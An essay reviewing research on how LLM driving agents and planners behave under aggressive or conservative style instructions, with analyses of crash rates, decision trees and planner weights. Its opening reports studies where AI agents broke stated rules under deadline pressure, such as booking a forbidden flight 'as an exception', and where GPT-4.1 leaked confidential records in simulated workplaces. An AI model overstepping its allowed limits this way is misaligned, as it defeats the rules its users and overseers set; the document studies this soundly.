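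*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) examines conflicts between deadlines and rules outside driving. In one case, an AI agent had to get a user to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight. After finding that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, it booked a flight "as an exception", citing the urgency. In a control version with the same conflict but no urgency cues, the agent explained that no permitted route was available.

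Across their tests, the share of safety constraints that GPT-4o satisfied fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.692 to 0.468. GPT-4o also achieved its goals more often under high pressure, as one would expect if following the rules had made them harder to achieve. Its share of satisfied constraints still fell, from 0.683 to 0.511, when the rules were stated prominently and repeatedly. These tests combined urgency with tasks that were hard or impossible to complete within the rules, so the decline isn't due to urgency alone. A car stuck behind slow traffic with a passenger about to miss a train faces much the same combination, since the speed limit is one of the rules that make it harder to arrive on time.

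### Telling a model how much risk to like

No published text-only driving test appears to give current models explicit style instructions. The nearest evidence comes from experiments whose prompts assign the model a risk persona, a description of how willing it should be to take risks.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which companies race to develop AI. In each round, a player chooses Safe, which moves the company forward by 1 unit, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5. The leader at the end wins a large prize but may lose everything. The probability of that loss is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the leader chose Unsafe. Like a risky manoeuvre on the road, each Unsafe choice gains a little ground and raises the chance of disaster.

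The prompt described the company's executive as having one of six levels of appetite for risk. All seven models tested this way chose Unsafe more often at the highest level than at the lowest. The increase was 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 81.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. By contrast, among 341 people who played the game, willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe (correlation −0.015). Pham and colleagues conclude that the persona acts as an instruction and doesn't reveal a stable preference. The options were also called Safe and Unsafe, so a model told to like risk could choose Unsafe by its name, without calculating anything.

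How much a persona changed a model's choices depended on how the model played without one. In races with three to five players, GPT-5.4-nano with no persona chose Unsafe 84 per cent of the time when it was in the lead. The two most cautious personas cut this to 3 per cent, while the two boldest raised it only to 99. For GPT-5-nano, the rate without a persona was 20 per cent, which the same cautious personas cut to 6 and the bold ones raised to 63. If driving works the same way, "drive conservatively" will have the most effect on a bold model and "drive aggressively" on a cautious one. Comparing only those two instructions, with no neutral run, would not show this.

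An instruction can also change behaviour where a real risk preference would not. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever their attitude to risk. Telling models to be risk-averse nevertheless raised their average underbid from 2.67 to 4.71. Telling them to seek risk made Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid heavily but affected other models less. The driving equivalent would be a car that, when told to be aggressive, moves closer to a slow vehicle it can't pass.

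Chen, Kim and colleagues found a much smaller persona effect in *The Shadow Self* (2026). They placed GPT-4.1 in simulated workplaces where a harmless task offered an opportunity to misbehave, for example by sending confidential records to an outside service to save time. It took the risky action in 20 per cent of 400 scenarios with no persona, 25.75 per cent with a risk-tolerant one and 17 per cent with a risk-averse one. The cautious persona lowered the number of risky outcomes by only 12. Developers train models not to leak data or deceive people, and that training probably limits a persona's effect in these scenarios but not in a game about company strategy. It's hard to say whether driving is more like the game or the workplace scenarios. Changing lanes often seems a legitimate matter of taste, like a move in the game, but a persona should have less effect on whether a model cuts in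 front of a cyclist.

### From choosing to acting

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on written versions of their workplace scenarios. When they described the risky action and asked whether it was ethical, the model approved of it in 3.25 per cent of cases. When they offered the risky action and a harmless alternative as written options, it picked the risky one in 13.5 per cent. When it had to work through the situation with tools, it took the risky action in 20 per cent, as reported above. The written choice, the format Bao and colleagues used, therefore understated how often the model took the risky action when it could act.

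In a car, the difference could be larger or smaller than on paper. Bao and colleagues point out that a planner may soften a forceful merge to preserve a minimum headway, so the car drives more gently than the model chose. The chosen manoeuvre may also be physically impossible at the car's current speed. A written case ends with a single answer, but a model that controls a car through a merge, as in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), has to keep choosing as the gap opens or closes. A model that picks "merge forcefully" on paper might back off when the other driver doesn't brake, or it might carry on.

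## Driving rules and planner settings produced under each style

When a language model writes a driving program or chooses a planner's parameters, it determines how the car will behave in every situation the software covers, whereas its answer to a written traffic case determines only what the car does in that case. If the instruction "drive aggressively" changes the level of risk in the model's choices, the rules or parameters it produces should differ from those produced under a conservative instruction. They do differ, but it is much harder to tell whether the aggressive ones are riskier.

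### How ADRD writes a driver

ADRD, which Zeng and colleagues built on OpenAI's o3-mini, gives the model three jobs, including Planner and Coder. As the Planner, it reads a description of the road, a list of driving rules and a "driving target", which is the style instruction. It then writes tactics in plain English, each with a name, a condition for using it, a priority and the steps to take. As the Coder, it turns those tactics into a single Python function. The function is a decision tree, in which the answer to each question leads to another question or to an action. Once a second, it takes in the state of the surrounding traffic and returns one of highway-env's five actions.

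The function then drives the ego vehicle in the simulator. After a crash, the model acts as the Summarizer. It examines how the ego vehicle and nearby vehicles moved just before the collision, decides whether the tactics or the code was at fault, and writes advice for the next attempt.

One published tactic, "Active Lane Change Operation", applies when the car ahead is much closer than the safe distance and the gap is shrinking fast. The agent's car looks for enough room in the next lane, starting with the left, checks the speeds of the vehicles there, and changes lanes if it is safe. Otherwise it switches to another tactic, "Conservative Deceleration". The Coder has to turn phrases like "much closer" and "enough room" into metres, so part of the driving style depends on numbers the Planner didn't specify.

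The conservative prompt puts keeping speed or slowing down first and speeding up last. It lets the car change lanes for reasons such as an obstruction or the end of the lane, but not mainly to gain speed. The car may speed up or overtake only when every safety condition holds and the benefit is clear. Zeng and colleagues don't print the aggressive prompt, so it is unclear whether it reversed this order, asked for speed or permitted smaller gaps. Whatever the style, the Planner's general instructions also tell it to drive "safely and efficiently" and to obey the driving rules strictly.

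The following rules are illustrations of the two styles and do not come from ADRD:

```
Conservative (illustration)
if headway is under 2 seconds:
    if speed is above 20 m/s:              slower
    else if the next lane is clear
         for 60 m in both directions:      change lane
otherwise:                                 keep

Aggressive (illustration)
if headway is over 2 seconds:              faster
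else if there is a lane to the left
     and the gap ahead in it is over 30 m
     and the gap behind in it is over 20 m
     and the car behind gains under 3 m/s: left
else if the right lane passes those tests: right
else if headway is under 1 second:         slower
otherwise:                                 keep
```

In the opening example, where the headway is 1.5 seconds, the car slows down under the conservative rule. Under the aggressive rule, it moves into the left lane if the gap there passes the tests, and otherwise tries the right lane. If neither lane is suitable, it keeps its speed and gets closer to the vehicle ahead for three more seconds before slowing.

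The aggressive rule is longer mainly because a lane change needs checks that slowing down does not. Deleting the check on the car behind would make the rule shorter and more dangerous. Changing 20 metres to 5 would also make it more dangerous, without changing its structure.

### Shallow trees and deep trees

Zeng and colleagues compared trees written under the two prompts for a four-lane road with a vehicle density of 2.00. Density is a simulator setting for how closely traffic is packed, and the Farama Foundation lists its default as 1. The conservative tree was fairly shallow and simple, while the aggressive one was deeper and more complex. They show both trees as drawings, without counts.

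They do give counts for aggressive trees in lighter traffic, again on four lanes:

| Vehicle density | Nodes | Branches | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49 | 56 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 61 | 60 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 65 | 68 | 34 |

A node is a box in the drawing, a branch is a line between two boxes, and depth is the length of the longest path from the first question to an action. Zeng and colleagues interpret the increase to 34 as a sign that the model had to make finer distinctions in heavier traffic.

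The branch counts suggest that these drawings are flowcharts rather than true trees. In a true tree, exactly one branch leads to each node except the first, so there is one fewer branch than there are nodes. The first tree should therefore have 48 branches and the last 64, but the table lists 56 and 68, most likely because some paths rejoin, for example where several different answers lead to the same "slower" box. This would not affect the driving, but the node count would depend on how someone chose to draw the chart.

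If every branch is a yes or a no, each question accounts for two branches, and the programs contain 28, 30 and 34 questions. The number of questions therefore rose by about a fifth, while the density rose by two thirds. At a density of 1.25, the depth equals the number of questions, so nearly all of them must be on a single path, forming one long list of the form "if this, do that; otherwise, if this, do that". The jump in depth from 12 to 34 is mostly a change of layout, with four extra questions.

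A program's layout need not affect how the car drives. A program can sort headways into eight bands by checking seven thresholds in turn, or by checking the middle threshold first and halving the range each time, which takes three checks. Both versions put every headway in the same band. The table also has only one set of counts for each density, so it can't show how much two programs written under the same prompt would differ.

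### Whether a deep tree means more accidents

According to Zeng and colleagues, the aggressive tree is deeper because the model looks for the quickest way to complete the task, which "increases the likelihood of accidents", and so it reasons about the traffic in more detail. This explanation is plausible and fits the argument about stopping distances. But they report no crash rate for either style, so they have not shown that the aggressive style is less safe.

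ADRD's performance results don't separate conservative programs from aggressive ones. Over 20 random scenarios per setting, its programs drove for an average of 25.15 seconds on four lanes at a density of 2.00, 16.75 seconds on five lanes at 2.50, and 13.55 seconds on six lanes at 3.00.

The repair process could also have produced the deeper tree. The Summarizer acts only after a crash, and the Planner's prompt then gives it the option of adding new tactics to the old list or trying something new. If early aggressive programs crashed more often, they would have collected more rules. Depth would then reflect crashes during development, and the finished program might be safer than a shallower early draft. The aggressive instruction would still have caused more accidents at the start, but nobody could infer the finished program's crash rate from its tree.

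There was probably plenty to repair at a density of 2.00. The time limit was at least 25 seconds, because an average driving time can't exceed it. If all three roads had the same limit, the average run at a density of 3.00 lasted at most a little more than half of it. If the limit was the simulator's default of 40 seconds, even the average run at 2.00 ended 15 seconds early.

The trees for lighter traffic count somewhat against this explanation. Zeng and colleagues chose low densities so that the aggressive programs would mostly avoid collisions during development, and the model still wrote at least 28 questions. Aggressive driving may need many conditions even when there are few crashes to learn from. A conservative tree for the same light traffic would help to settle this, but Zeng and colleagues don't report one.

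Work on other software shows that repeated revision can make a program more complex, regardless of driving style. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 coding agents extend their own programs as the requirements grew. Complexity became more concentrated in the most complex functions in 77 per cent of runs, because the agents tended to patch new logic into existing functions. Asking for cleaner code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline in quality. ADRD is especially prone to this problem because its Coder must return the whole controller as one function every time.

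*Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) reports that when prompts vaguely asked models to improve their code, one model's program grew more than 40-fold in length, with hardly any gain in correctness after the first few turns. This result probably overstates the problem for ADRD, whose Summarizer gives much more specific advice based on an actual crash. These experiments did not involve driving, but they show that a longer program is weak evidence of closer reasoning.

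The repair process also works against an aggressive instruction. The Summarizer's prompt lists "overly aggressive strategies" among the faults to look for. Only collisions trigger a revision, so a program that stays safely behind a slow lorry is never revised for being too cautious. After several repairs, a program written to be aggressive may have lost much of its aggressiveness. Comparing finished trees could therefore understate the effect of the style instruction.

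Keeping every draft would help separate these effects. If the first aggressive draft is already deeper than the first conservative one, crash repair can't fully explain the difference in depth. If it also crashes more in the same traffic, Zeng and colleagues' claim about accidents is right for unrepaired programs. Testing the drafts after equal numbers of repairs would show whether the extra conditions had removed the danger.

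### What the simulator lets a cautious program leave out

ADRD's cars have five speeds, from 20 to 40 m/s. At 20 m/s, a "slower" command has the same effect as "keep", according to the Farama Foundation. If a car at that speed is 25 metres behind another travelling at 15 m/s, a program that responds to every danger with "slower" will issue that command five times in a row and then hit the car in front. At the lowest speed, a conservative program therefore needs some of the same checks as an aggressive one.

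Slowing down usually works well in this simulator. The cautious models in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* slowed down even where changing lanes would have been safer. A conservative program can be short here because one response covers most situations, so its shallow tree may reflect the simulator as much as any simplicity in cautious driving.

Even a careful car needs more conditions in its rules for city driving, because it has to stop for red lights, pedestrians and stationary traffic. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write programs that control the steering, throttle and brake in CARLA and, in a separate role, to create increasingly difficult traffic for those programs to handle. It used no style instructions. In a town not used during development, a mixture of programs from different stages completed 71 per cent of runs without a collision, a red-light violation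 or running out of time, compared with 62 per cent for the newest program alone.

The newest programs tended to do worse in traffic that earlier ones had handled well. ADRD also revises its most recent version in response to the latest failures, so a repair that prevents one crash could undo good behaviour or change the driving style in unrelated situations.

### From a rider's words to Apollo's settings

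Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, kept the driving program and changed its settings. They used Apollo, an open-source driving system that plans the car's speed by searching for the trajectory with the lowest cost:

cost = w_s × position error + w_v × speed error + w_a × acceleration + w_j × jerk

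Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and each term sums squared values along the planned trajectory. A similar formula chooses the sideways path. The two formulas, plus limits on acceleration and on how steeply the car may cross the lane, have twelve numbers to set. The middle-strength aggressive setting gives speed error a weight of 30 and jerk a weight of 0.2, while the conservative one uses 10 and 3. The conservative setting therefore weights jerk 45 times as heavily, relative to speed error, as the aggressive one does.

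The language model classifies the rider's command as aggressive, normal or conservative, and the software loads the matching set of parameters, which the researchers prepared in advance. If the model misunderstands the command, it may select the wrong style, but the parameters will still come from one of the prepared sets.

Sorting a rider's command into a driving style is easy when the rider names the style and harder when the command is implicit, such as a remark about being late or feeling unwell. Bi and colleagues had eight language models write example commands. GPT-4.1 labelled each one with a style, DeepSeek-Chat checked the label, and people reviewed the ambiguous cases. When a rider speaks, the system uses retrieval-augmented generation to find the three most similar examples and add them to the prompt.

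In tests of seven fairly small models on sets of 80 commands, retrieval raised average accuracy from 93.6 to 97.0 per cent on explicit commands and from 71.8 to 82.0 per cent on implicit ones. The largest model, Gemma-4-31B, gained only 2.4 points on implicit commands because it was already more accurate without retrieval. Even with retrieval, the average model misread about 14 of the 80 implicit commands, and the published scores don't show how often it mistook a request for gentle driving for an aggressive one.

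Measuring accuracy also requires each remark to have a correct style. If the researchers labelled the test commands in the same way as the examples, a high score mostly reflects agreement with other language models about what riders want. A rider who mentions being late may want the car to pull out from behind a lorry sooner or drive faster, or may only want sympathy, but this system can only adjust how the car changes lanes.

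### How the Apollo styles got their numbers

To build the parameter sets, Bi and colleagues simulated one lane change many times with different settings. The ego vehicle started at 126 km/h, with other vehicles travelling at 80 km/h and an initial time to collision of 5.5 seconds, which works out at a gap of about 70 metres. They excluded settings that made planning fail or took the car over the road boundary. That left 425 valid runs. (The text gives the original total as 488, but the table gives 465, which is the figure that agrees with the 40 invalid runs.)

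They then used K-means clustering, which divides data into a chosen number of groups of similar items, and got 97 aggressive, 175 normal and 153 conservative runs. Because the number of groups was set in advance, this doesn't show that lane changes fall naturally into three styles.

The clustering gave lane-change time a weight of about 25 per cent, sideways acceleration 32 per cent, steering and turning rate 36 per cent, and forward acceleration 7 per cent. Distance to other vehicles had no weight, although the researchers recorded every vehicle's position. "Aggressive" therefore describes how briskly a driver changes lanes, not how close they come to other cars. Two otherwise identical lane changes would belong to the same group even if one cut in 5 metres ahead of another car and the other 50 metres ahead.

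Bi and colleagues picked three settings of supposedly increasing strength within each style. They put all the measurements on a common scale and scored each run by its distance from the average of all valid runs. This is an odd way to grade the normal style, because the "strongest" normal setting is the one furthest from average. The score also doesn't show the direction in which a run differs from the average.

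They tested the nine settings in random traffic on a simulated stretch of Austrian motorway. The average lane-change times, in seconds, were:

| Style | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Conservative | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The styles come out in the intended order, with maximum sideways acceleration falling from 3.5 m/s² in the sharpest setting to 2.0 m/s² in the gentlest. The grades within the aggressive style, however, are in reverse order, so a rider who asked for the most aggressive one, grade 3, would get the mildest. Grade 3 changes lanes more slowly and gently than grade 1 and is almost indistinguishable from the first normal setting.

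Anyone reading the settings could have suspected this before the test. Aggressive grade 3 penalises forward acceleration and abrupt sideways movement more than grade 1 does, and it has a lower limit on how steeply the car can cross the lane.

At 30 m/s, a car travels about 100 metres during a lane change under the middle aggressive setting and about 165 metres under the middle conservative one. The aggressive car spends less time straddling two lanes, but the driver behind has about two fewer seconds to notice it. Which of these matters more depends on the gap between the cars, and Bi and colleagues report no gaps, headways or crashes. Their results are good evidence that parameters can produce recognisably different lane changes, but they leave the effect on safety unknown.

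One setting puts the conservative car at a disadvantage. The conservative sets limit planned braking to 2.5 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² in the aggressive sets, presumably for comfort. By the earlier stopping formula, with the speed, reaction time and braking leader from its first example, the car needs a gap of about 154 metres under the conservative limit and 124 metres under the aggressive one. None of the twelve parameters sets a following distance or a target speed, so nothing in the conservative set makes the car keep the extra 30 metres. The gentler braking is therefore less safe here, unless another part of Apollo takes over and brakes harder in an emergency.

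### When the model sets the weights itself

Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, gave the language model more freedom. GPT-4o-mini set six weights from 1 to 10, for factors such as speed, smoothness and collision risk, and the reference speed the planner aimed for. The rider saw a plain-language description of the change and could confirm or correct it before the new settings took effect.

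The model chose settings that seem sensible for each request. For "Be conservative", it set the speed weight to 4, the acceleration penalty to 6 and the planner's reference speed to 10 m/s. For "We are very late, please be quick", it set them to 9, 2 and 20 m/s. The driving changed far less than the settings. In a merge among other vehicles, the car averaged 3.14 m/s with the conservative request and 3.52 m/s with the urgent one, and the merge took 10.4 and 10.0 seconds. Traffic slowed the car in both cases. Average acceleration was 0.28 m/s² under both requests, despite the threefold difference in its penalty.

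The ride was slower and smoother than the parameters alone would lead a reader to expect, though it might have matched them on an open road. The same setting can have almost no effect in one place and a large effect in another, so a single test is a poor guide to what a style instruction does.

A small change in the weights can also cause a collision. In a separate test, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues gave the model two descriptions of the road. The first put safety ahead of progress, while the second stated that the car had already joined the lane, the way ahead was clear and there was no immediate risk of collision. The second description produced a speed weight of 7 and a collision-risk weight of 5, compared with 3 and 8 for the first. When the researchers applied the second set of weights before the car had merged, it collided with a vehicle that didn't give way. Switching between the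 two sets at the right moment avoided the crash.

The second set of weights doesn't look alarming. The model had also given collision risk a weight of 5 when a rider reported feeling dizzy, and a program that only checked whether each weight lay between 1 and 10 would have accepted the set. The planner also had a separate, heavy penalty for trajectories with a high predicted chance of collision, which the language model couldn't change. But the mistake was in the description of the road, and neither the range check nor the penalty would test whether that description was true.

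### Reading code and reading parameters

An inspector can read a program's code to trace a decision from the traffic to the action. To find out whether one of ADRD's programs would take the left-hand gap in the opening example, they can enter the distances and speeds and follow the result of each check. They can also notice a missing check. For example, the program described earlier has no check for stopped vehicles more than 5 metres away.

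ADRD's functions run so quickly that an engineer can also put a million recorded traffic scenes through a conservative program and an aggressive one in a couple of seconds and list every scene where their actions differ. Reading those scenes would reveal more about risk preference than counting nodes, such as whether the aggressive program accepts smaller gaps or only overtakes when the next lane is empty. The comparison can't show what happens after the first different action, because from then on the two cars would meet different traffic.

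Long programs are harder to check. In a program that checks 34 conditions in order, the last rule applies only if no earlier rule has chosen an action, so moving a rule can change the driving even when the text of every rule stays the same.

Parameters are much easier to compare, and limits are the most informative of them. An engineer can see from the limit alone that the Apollo planner, in its conservative setting, will not plan to brake harder than 2.5 m/s². A weight is less informative because its effect depends on the other weights and on the traffic. The engineer has to run the planner on a particular scene to learn whether the car will take a gap with a jerk weight of 3.

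Parameter names can also be misleading. Apollo's "vehicle buffer margin" is 1.0 in the conservative sets and 0.3 or 0.5 in the aggressive ones. According to Bi and colleagues, a larger value widens the region in which the planner may place the path and can let the car run closer to the edge, rather than adding room around the car as the name suggests.

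## Crashes and speed in highway simulations

In a simple highway simulator, researchers can test the same car in the same traffic under several instructions and count the crashes, which they could only infer from code and planner settings. Kou and colleagues did this with PADriver, which drives in highway-env using an overhead image of the road. A sentence in its prompt selects a slow, normal or fast mode.

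### How PADriver rates danger and picks an action

At every step, PADriver briefly describes the scene, gives each of the five actions a danger level from 0 to 9, and then names the one it will take. A separate mark rules out an action entirely, such as moving left when another car is alongside.

PADriver learned these levels from examples that a program had labelled using each nearby vehicle's distance and relative speed. A vehicle in the car's own lane raises the danger of keeping speed, speeding up and slowing down, while a vehicle in another lane raises the danger of changing lanes. The program gives each action the highest level that any one vehicle produces. The published outline would rate speeding up and slowing down as equally dangerous, but in Kou and colleagues' example speeding up gets 9 and slowing down gets 4, so the outline must leave something out.

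No formula connects the mode to the danger levels. Kou and colleagues trained the model on drives by nearly 20 people, who drove the simulated car and rated each drive as just following, overtaking now and then, or trying to get ahead of everyone. These three ratings presumably correspond to the three modes. If so, the fast mode imitates people racing in a simulator, where a crash has no real consequences, so it is weak evidence of how a general-purpose LLM would interpret a request to hurry.

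In the example, moving left had a danger level of 1, slowing down 4, moving right 5, keeping speed 7 and speeding up 9. According to Kou and colleagues, the fast mode could keep its speed here and accept a danger level of 7. In their illustrations, however, the model moves right both in fast mode and under a prompt that puts safety and comfort first, even though it had rated moving left as much safer. The danger levels seem to influence the model's choice but not determine it.

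PADriver's chosen actions had a mean danger level of 1.36 in slow mode, 1.75 in normal mode and 3.22 in fast mode. The human drives averaged 2.02, at almost the same speed as normal mode. PADriver rates the danger before it chooses, so the difference between modes can't come only from failing to notice danger. The mean danger level is therefore a more direct sign of risk preference than a crash count. But it doesn't show how often fast mode chose actions rated 8 or 9, which may have caused most of the crashes.

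### Thirteen failures against one

Kou and colleagues tested each mode in the same 30 traffic scenes, on a four-lane road with a traffic density of 2. A run fails if it ends before the full 30 seconds, which in highway-env normally means the car crashed. The table gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for each failure rate, based on 30 runs.

| Mode | Average speed | Runs completed | Failure rate (95% interval) | Steps spent on "keep" |
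|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 66 km/h | 29 of 30 | 1–17% | 87% |
| Normal | 72 km/h | 25 of 30 | 7–34% | 92% |
| Fast | 87 km/h | 17 of 30 | 27–61% | 76% |

The slow and fast intervals don't overlap. If the two modes were equally safe, a difference as large as 13 failures in fast mode against 1 in slow mode would occur about four times in 10,000. The difference between 1 failure in slow mode and 5 in normal mode could easily be luck, so these runs don't establish that slow is safer than normal.

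A faster car covers more distance in 30 seconds, but that explains very little of the difference in failures. The fast mode's average speed was 31 per cent higher, so if every metre carried the same risk as in slow mode, it would be expected to fail 1.3 times in 30 runs. Even if the slow mode's true failure rate were 17 per cent, the top of its interval, the expected number would be only about six. Under the relationship that Elvik and colleagues found between speed and injury accidents on real roads, one failure would become about three.

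The wording of the instruction probably explains more. The fast prompt instructs the model to maintain speed, "which means avoiding taking action" slower. The slow prompt tells it to avoid the faster action and to minimise lane changes. In dense traffic, a car that avoids braking has to change lanes to avoid a collision. The experiment therefore tests the effect of telling the model not to brake at least as much as the effect of telling it to hurry. An instruction such as "we're in a hurry, but drive safely" might have had a much smaller effect.

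The fast car also changed speed or lane in 24 per cent of steps, compared with 13 per cent in slow mode, and the measure of nearby vehicles was about 50 per cent higher in fast mode. Kou and colleagues don't report lane changes separately, so it is unclear from the figures whether each lane change became more dangerous or the car made more of them. They also averaged speed over completed runs only, so if the runs that crashed were the fastest, the true difference in speed was larger than 31 per cent.

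Driving skill also had a large effect. When Kou and colleagues removed both the scene description and the danger levels, the fast mode completed just 3 runs at an average of 69 km/h, while the full system in slow mode completed 29 at nearly the same speed. PADriver's slow mode was also 44 per cent faster than DiLu and completed one more run (29 against 28). Within PADriver, though, asking for speed made driving much less safe.

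The fast mode did even worse in denser traffic. On a six-lane road, it completed 15 runs at a density of 2 but only 7 at a density of 3, though its speed was almost the same. Kou and colleagues didn't test the slow mode at the higher density, so it is unknown whether the gap between the modes widens in heavy traffic, as the accepted-risk threshold would predict.

### A style that applies only when the road looks safe

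In *RESPOND*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to let a driver choose a style without increasing crashes. Their system divides the car's surroundings into a grid of 15 cells and gives each a risk level. When the risk ahead or behind reaches 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, stored safe actions and fixed rules take priority. Below that, the system may follow personal preferences, such as speeding up whenever the risk in front is under 0.6. A person taught it a "Sporty" style in about 20 decisions by replacing its proposed actions with bolder ones.

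In highway-env, on four lanes at a density of 2, the default system finished every run without a collision, while the Sporty version did so in 80 per cent of runs. The text doesn't give the number of runs, but the system's success rates are all multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests 20 runs each. If so, a difference of four crashes to none would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence that the Sporty version crashes more often.

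If the drop is real, the threshold has a weakness. A car that speeds up while the risk is low reaches the next slow vehicle sooner and with less room, and by the time the safety rules take over, there may be no safe action left. Chen and colleagues conclude that personal preferences never override safety-critical responses, but even if that is true of every decision, the preferences can still make dangerous situations more common.

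### Styles learned in training

An older experiment used style instructions to train a separate controller. In *Human-centric Reward Optimization*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 advise a network that was learning to drive in highway-env. At each step, the network chose an action, and GPT-3.5, prompted with a driving style, chose one too. The network received a reward of 1 if the two matched and 0 otherwise, combined with the ordinary reward for speed and avoiding collisions. By the end of training, the network chose the same action as GPT-3.5 about half the time.

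Under the aggressive prompt, the agent mostly asked for top speed and stayed in its lane. It chose "faster" for 84 per cent of its actions, compared with 0.7 per cent under the conservative prompt and 10 per cent with no style in the prompt. Because "faster" does nothing once the car has reached its highest target speed, the 84 per cent figure doesn't mean that the car was accelerating for most of the drive. Lane changes made up only 2 per cent of the aggressive agent's actions, compared with 10 per cent with no style.

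One table in this paper lists collision scores of −0.05 for an agent rewarded only for safety and −0.20 for an agent rewarded only for efficiency. These scores could be mistaken for those of a cautious and an aggressive driver, but they are unrelated to the style prompts. The same table gives some evidence against a fixed trade-off between speed and safety. An agent whose reward combined safety, efficiency and GPT-3.5's advice scored slightly higher for speed than the efficiency-only agent (0.75 against 0.72) and had fewer collisions (−0.12 against −0.20).

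Zhou and colleagues plot collision probability for each style, but their text discusses only speed and lane changes and gives no collision figures. The action scores may offer an indirect clue about crashes. The aggressive agent's scores of 0.83721 and 0.02326 match 36/43 and 1/43 to five decimal places, while the conservative agent's match 1/150 and 2/150. If each agent was given five test runs of 30 decisions, the conservative agent finished all of them, but the aggressive agent's total can't have been 150, so some of its runs must have ended early. This is a guess based on rounded numbers, and confirming it would require the original logs.

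*From Words to Wheels* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the whole reward function. Its system, Words2Wheels, starts with a database of eight driving styles, each with a reward function and a trained policy (the network that drives). Given a command, GPT-4o retrieves the three most relevant reward functions. Unless the database already has a style for a similar command, GPT-4o then writes new functions based on the closest of the three, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on each. GPT-4o compares the policies with ordinary human driving on the two measurements it selects as most relevant, such as speed or headway, and keeps the best match.

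The system drove faster and accelerated harder when told to "drive aggressively", and left larger gaps when told to drive conservatively. But the aggressive policy kept a longer, and so safer, time headway than one would expect. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o didn't prioritise that measurement. A model that defines a style by two measurements leaves the others to chance, in this case including time headway, which matters a great deal for safety.

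The system also inferred driving styles from remarks about being late. When Han and colleagues gave it only conservative and normal examples and the remark "I'm going to be late for the train", it wrote a new reward function that produced faster and jerkier driving. After storing that remark, it reused the style for someone who was late for a party or late to pick up a child from school.

Ten licensed drivers compared Words2Wheels with a standard car-following model in 1,000 trials. They judged that Words2Wheels fitted the command better in 72 per cent of trials and worse in 9 per cent. The standard model is a weak baseline because it can't respond to commands at all. The drivers were also judging the match to the command rather than safety, and a car that followed dangerously closely could match "Drive as fast as you can" very well. Han and colleagues do not report crashes by style, and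 the car could only follow another vehicle, so the simulations left out a whole class of risky manoeuvres.

### When caution means always slowing down

A car can also have few crashes because it hardly takes part in traffic. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, a prompt that put safety first but also asked for about 30 m/s when safe. Gemma averaged only 20.7 m/s over 100 highway runs.

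The models were cautious even where the prompt told them otherwise. The prompt said to change lanes if the time to collision was below 2 seconds in the current lane and above 3 in a neighbouring one. In a test scene where it was 1 second in the current lane and 4 in the right lane, both models slowed down instead. In another, where it was 6 seconds in the current lane, the prompt permitted speeding up, but both kept their speed. At least some of this caution was therefore a failure to follow instructions, so a passenger couldn't count on a different style prompt to remove it.

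The loss of speed from driving cautiously is clearest on the simulator's merging road. Qwen averaged 25.6 m/s and finished 31 per cent of runs without a collision, while Gemma averaged 21.4 m/s and finished 75 per cent. A conventional network trained by reinforcement learning averaged 27.4 m/s and finished 73 per cent. Gemma was therefore much slower than that network but no safer, and Qwen was slower and crashed far more often. Since both models had the same prompt, the difference between them shows how much of a car's apparent style can come from the model.

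Anvar and colleagues point out that the simulator makes slow cars look safer than they are, because other vehicles overtake them and drive away, leaving the road around them empty. PADriver's slow mode also had fewer vehicles nearby, so it probably benefited in the same way.

In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) studied whether stored experience helps LLM drivers. As a control, they tested a cautious instruction by itself, adding "drive defensively; when uncertain, prefer SLOWER" to GPT-4o-mini's prompt. On highway-env's merging road, the number of runs without a collision rose from 51 to 98 out of 100, a better result than any of the memory systems achieved with the first set of practice drives they tested.

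The model reached that figure by choosing "slower" 99.9 per cent of the time. A script that always slows down also scored 98 per cent, while one that always keeps its speed crashed in every run. An agent can therefore do very well on this road without judging any gap. The simulator enforces a minimum speed, but a real car that always slowed down would end up stopped on the highway.

Jia and Li also used a stricter measure of success, which requires a run to have no collision, no timeout and an average speed of at least 90 per cent of the uninstructed model's. That threshold is 21.8 m/s, and the script that always slows down averages 21.0. A set of written rules that made the model drive in the same way scored zero on this measure, against 40 per cent for the model with no extra instruction. The cautious sentence produced almost identical actions, so it must have scored close to zero too,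 although it nearly doubled the success rate on the less strict measure. The stricter result depends on a difference of less than 1 m/s, and many passengers would gladly travel 13 per cent slower to avoid a 49 per cent chance of a crash.

Text with no driving advice also made the model drive more cautiously. When Jia and Li added several hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of irrelevant text to the prompt, the collision-free share rose from 51 to 80 per cent, and the model slowed down more often in the first few steps. Researchers who compare a long conservative prompt with no prompt could mistake this for an effect of the style.

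Past experience could also change an agent's driving style. In one test, the vehicle ahead sometimes tapped its brakes twice and then braked hard. To succeed, a driver had to avoid a crash and still make good progress. A scripted driver succeeded every time, but no LLM agent succeeded in any of the 20 dangerous runs. With the same instructions, an agent modelled on DiLu crashed in all 20 after one set of eight practice drives, and after another set it avoided crashing but drove too slowly to succeed.

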